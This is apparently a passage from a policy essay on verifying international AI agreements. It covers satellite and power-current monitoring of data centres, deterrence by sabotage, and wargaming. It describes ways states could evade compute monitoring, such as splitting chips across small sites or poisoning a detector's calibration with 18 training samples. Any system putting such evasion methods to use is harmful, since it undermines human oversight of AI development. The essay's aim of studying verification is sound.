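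Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 powerful chips, because the cooling equipment is visible, but they may miss smaller ones. A government might therefore hide 100,000 chips by splitting them among twenty buildings of 5,000 each, though it would also need to hide the purchases and keep the staff quiet. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding data centres underwater, but says it's unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train the most advanced models.

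Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can guard it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of fences and gates, to stop anyone moving chips in or out, could be ready within two years. Checking what the chips compute is harder, because the owner will not want a rival to see its models.

Cankaya and colleagues propose getting around this with a device on every cable leaving the data centre. It would make a short digital fingerprint of each piece of traffic and give inspectors only the fingerprints. The inspectors could later pick some at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 at random would give about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of finding at least one false record. The design still needs a working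 prototype, and it would not reveal a hidden computation whose results never left the building.

Inspectors could also measure the electricity chips use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a program on the current drawn during permitted activity, mainly answering users' requests and sitting idle, so that it would raise an alarm when the pattern differed. Kimpson then hid short bursts of forbidden training among the permitted activity. The program caught all 188 bursts that could be scored, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

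These results are impressive for a single chip, but would be hard to use in a large data centre. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour, so they would have to combine the signals. The operator could also cheat while the alarm level is being set. Kimpson set it using 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training to them made the program miss one type of hidden training completely, with no extra alarms to warn the inspectors.

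*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several independent checks in addition to sensors, including whistleblower protection, staff interviews and ordinary spying. These need little new technology, but they work only if somebody involved in the cheating talks or reveals something by accident. That seems less likely where exposing a state secret can mean a long prison sentence.

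None of this helps much with deployed weapons. Kahl writes that military AI is hard to identify because software with military uses may sit on civilian networks, and a drone that carries AI looks much like one that doesn't. Sun adds that when a weapon is officially under human control, the human's role is often a formality, so inspectors would need evidence that the operator could really intervene. The methods closest to working would enforce limits on training very large models, but diplomats in Geneva and Shenzhen were mainly discussing who decides to use force, which is the hardest thing to check.

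### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states can restrain one another without a treaty. Superintelligence, which they defined as AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could give its owner overwhelming power, so a rival would have good reason to stop a project that seemed close to building it. The rival could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks on power stations and data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try to seize a monopoly. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

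Their theory requires no trust and little inspection, and it relies on abilities that states already have. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010 without starting a war.

Critics have questioned almost every step. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that a government may not be able to see how close its rival is, because progress can come from a new method that needs no new data centre. The government could then strike too late or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project whose owners kept copies of their work in several places. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, compared the theory unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, in which a government threatens to retaliate after an attack.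 Under this theory, a government would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival first, based on a guess about the rival's software.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 that deterrence has never needed perfect information or precise thresholds. That is true, but the Cold War also shows how dangerous imperfect information can be. The original paper recommended that governments build data centres away from cities and explain to each other how they would escalate. Rivals would need diplomatic channels to explain this, so the theory depends on some of the communication that supporters of CBMs want.

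Even if the threat worked, it would apply only to a bid for superintelligence, because no government is likely to risk a war to stop its rival from buying better drones. If one country openly came close to superintelligence, and its rival knew this and could interfere but did nothing, that would be strong evidence against the theory in its main case.

### What wargames show

Governments have not yet tested a serious limit on AI, so researchers have used games to simulate the rivalry. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams represent governments and AI companies, choose research and policies over several rounds, and can make agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. This is consistent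 with both Gray's pessimism and the argument for verification. But the findings come from facilitators' observations, without a comparison group, and players who break a treaty face no real military or electoral consequences.

In a controlled comparison, Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) gave security professionals similar crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They escalated less over the drone. If nobody dies, some incidents with autonomous weapons may therefore be less dangerous than diplomats fear.

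Language models could play such games far more cheaply than people, but so far they are poor substitutes. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but differed significantly in particular actions and in how they approached the crisis.

Researchers could test an AI incident channel by giving it to half the teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many in each group escalate after an accident. Suppose 40 percent of teams would escalate without the channel and 20 percent with it. Researchers would need about 160 games to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is nearly four times as many games as Gruetzemacher and colleagues had after four years.
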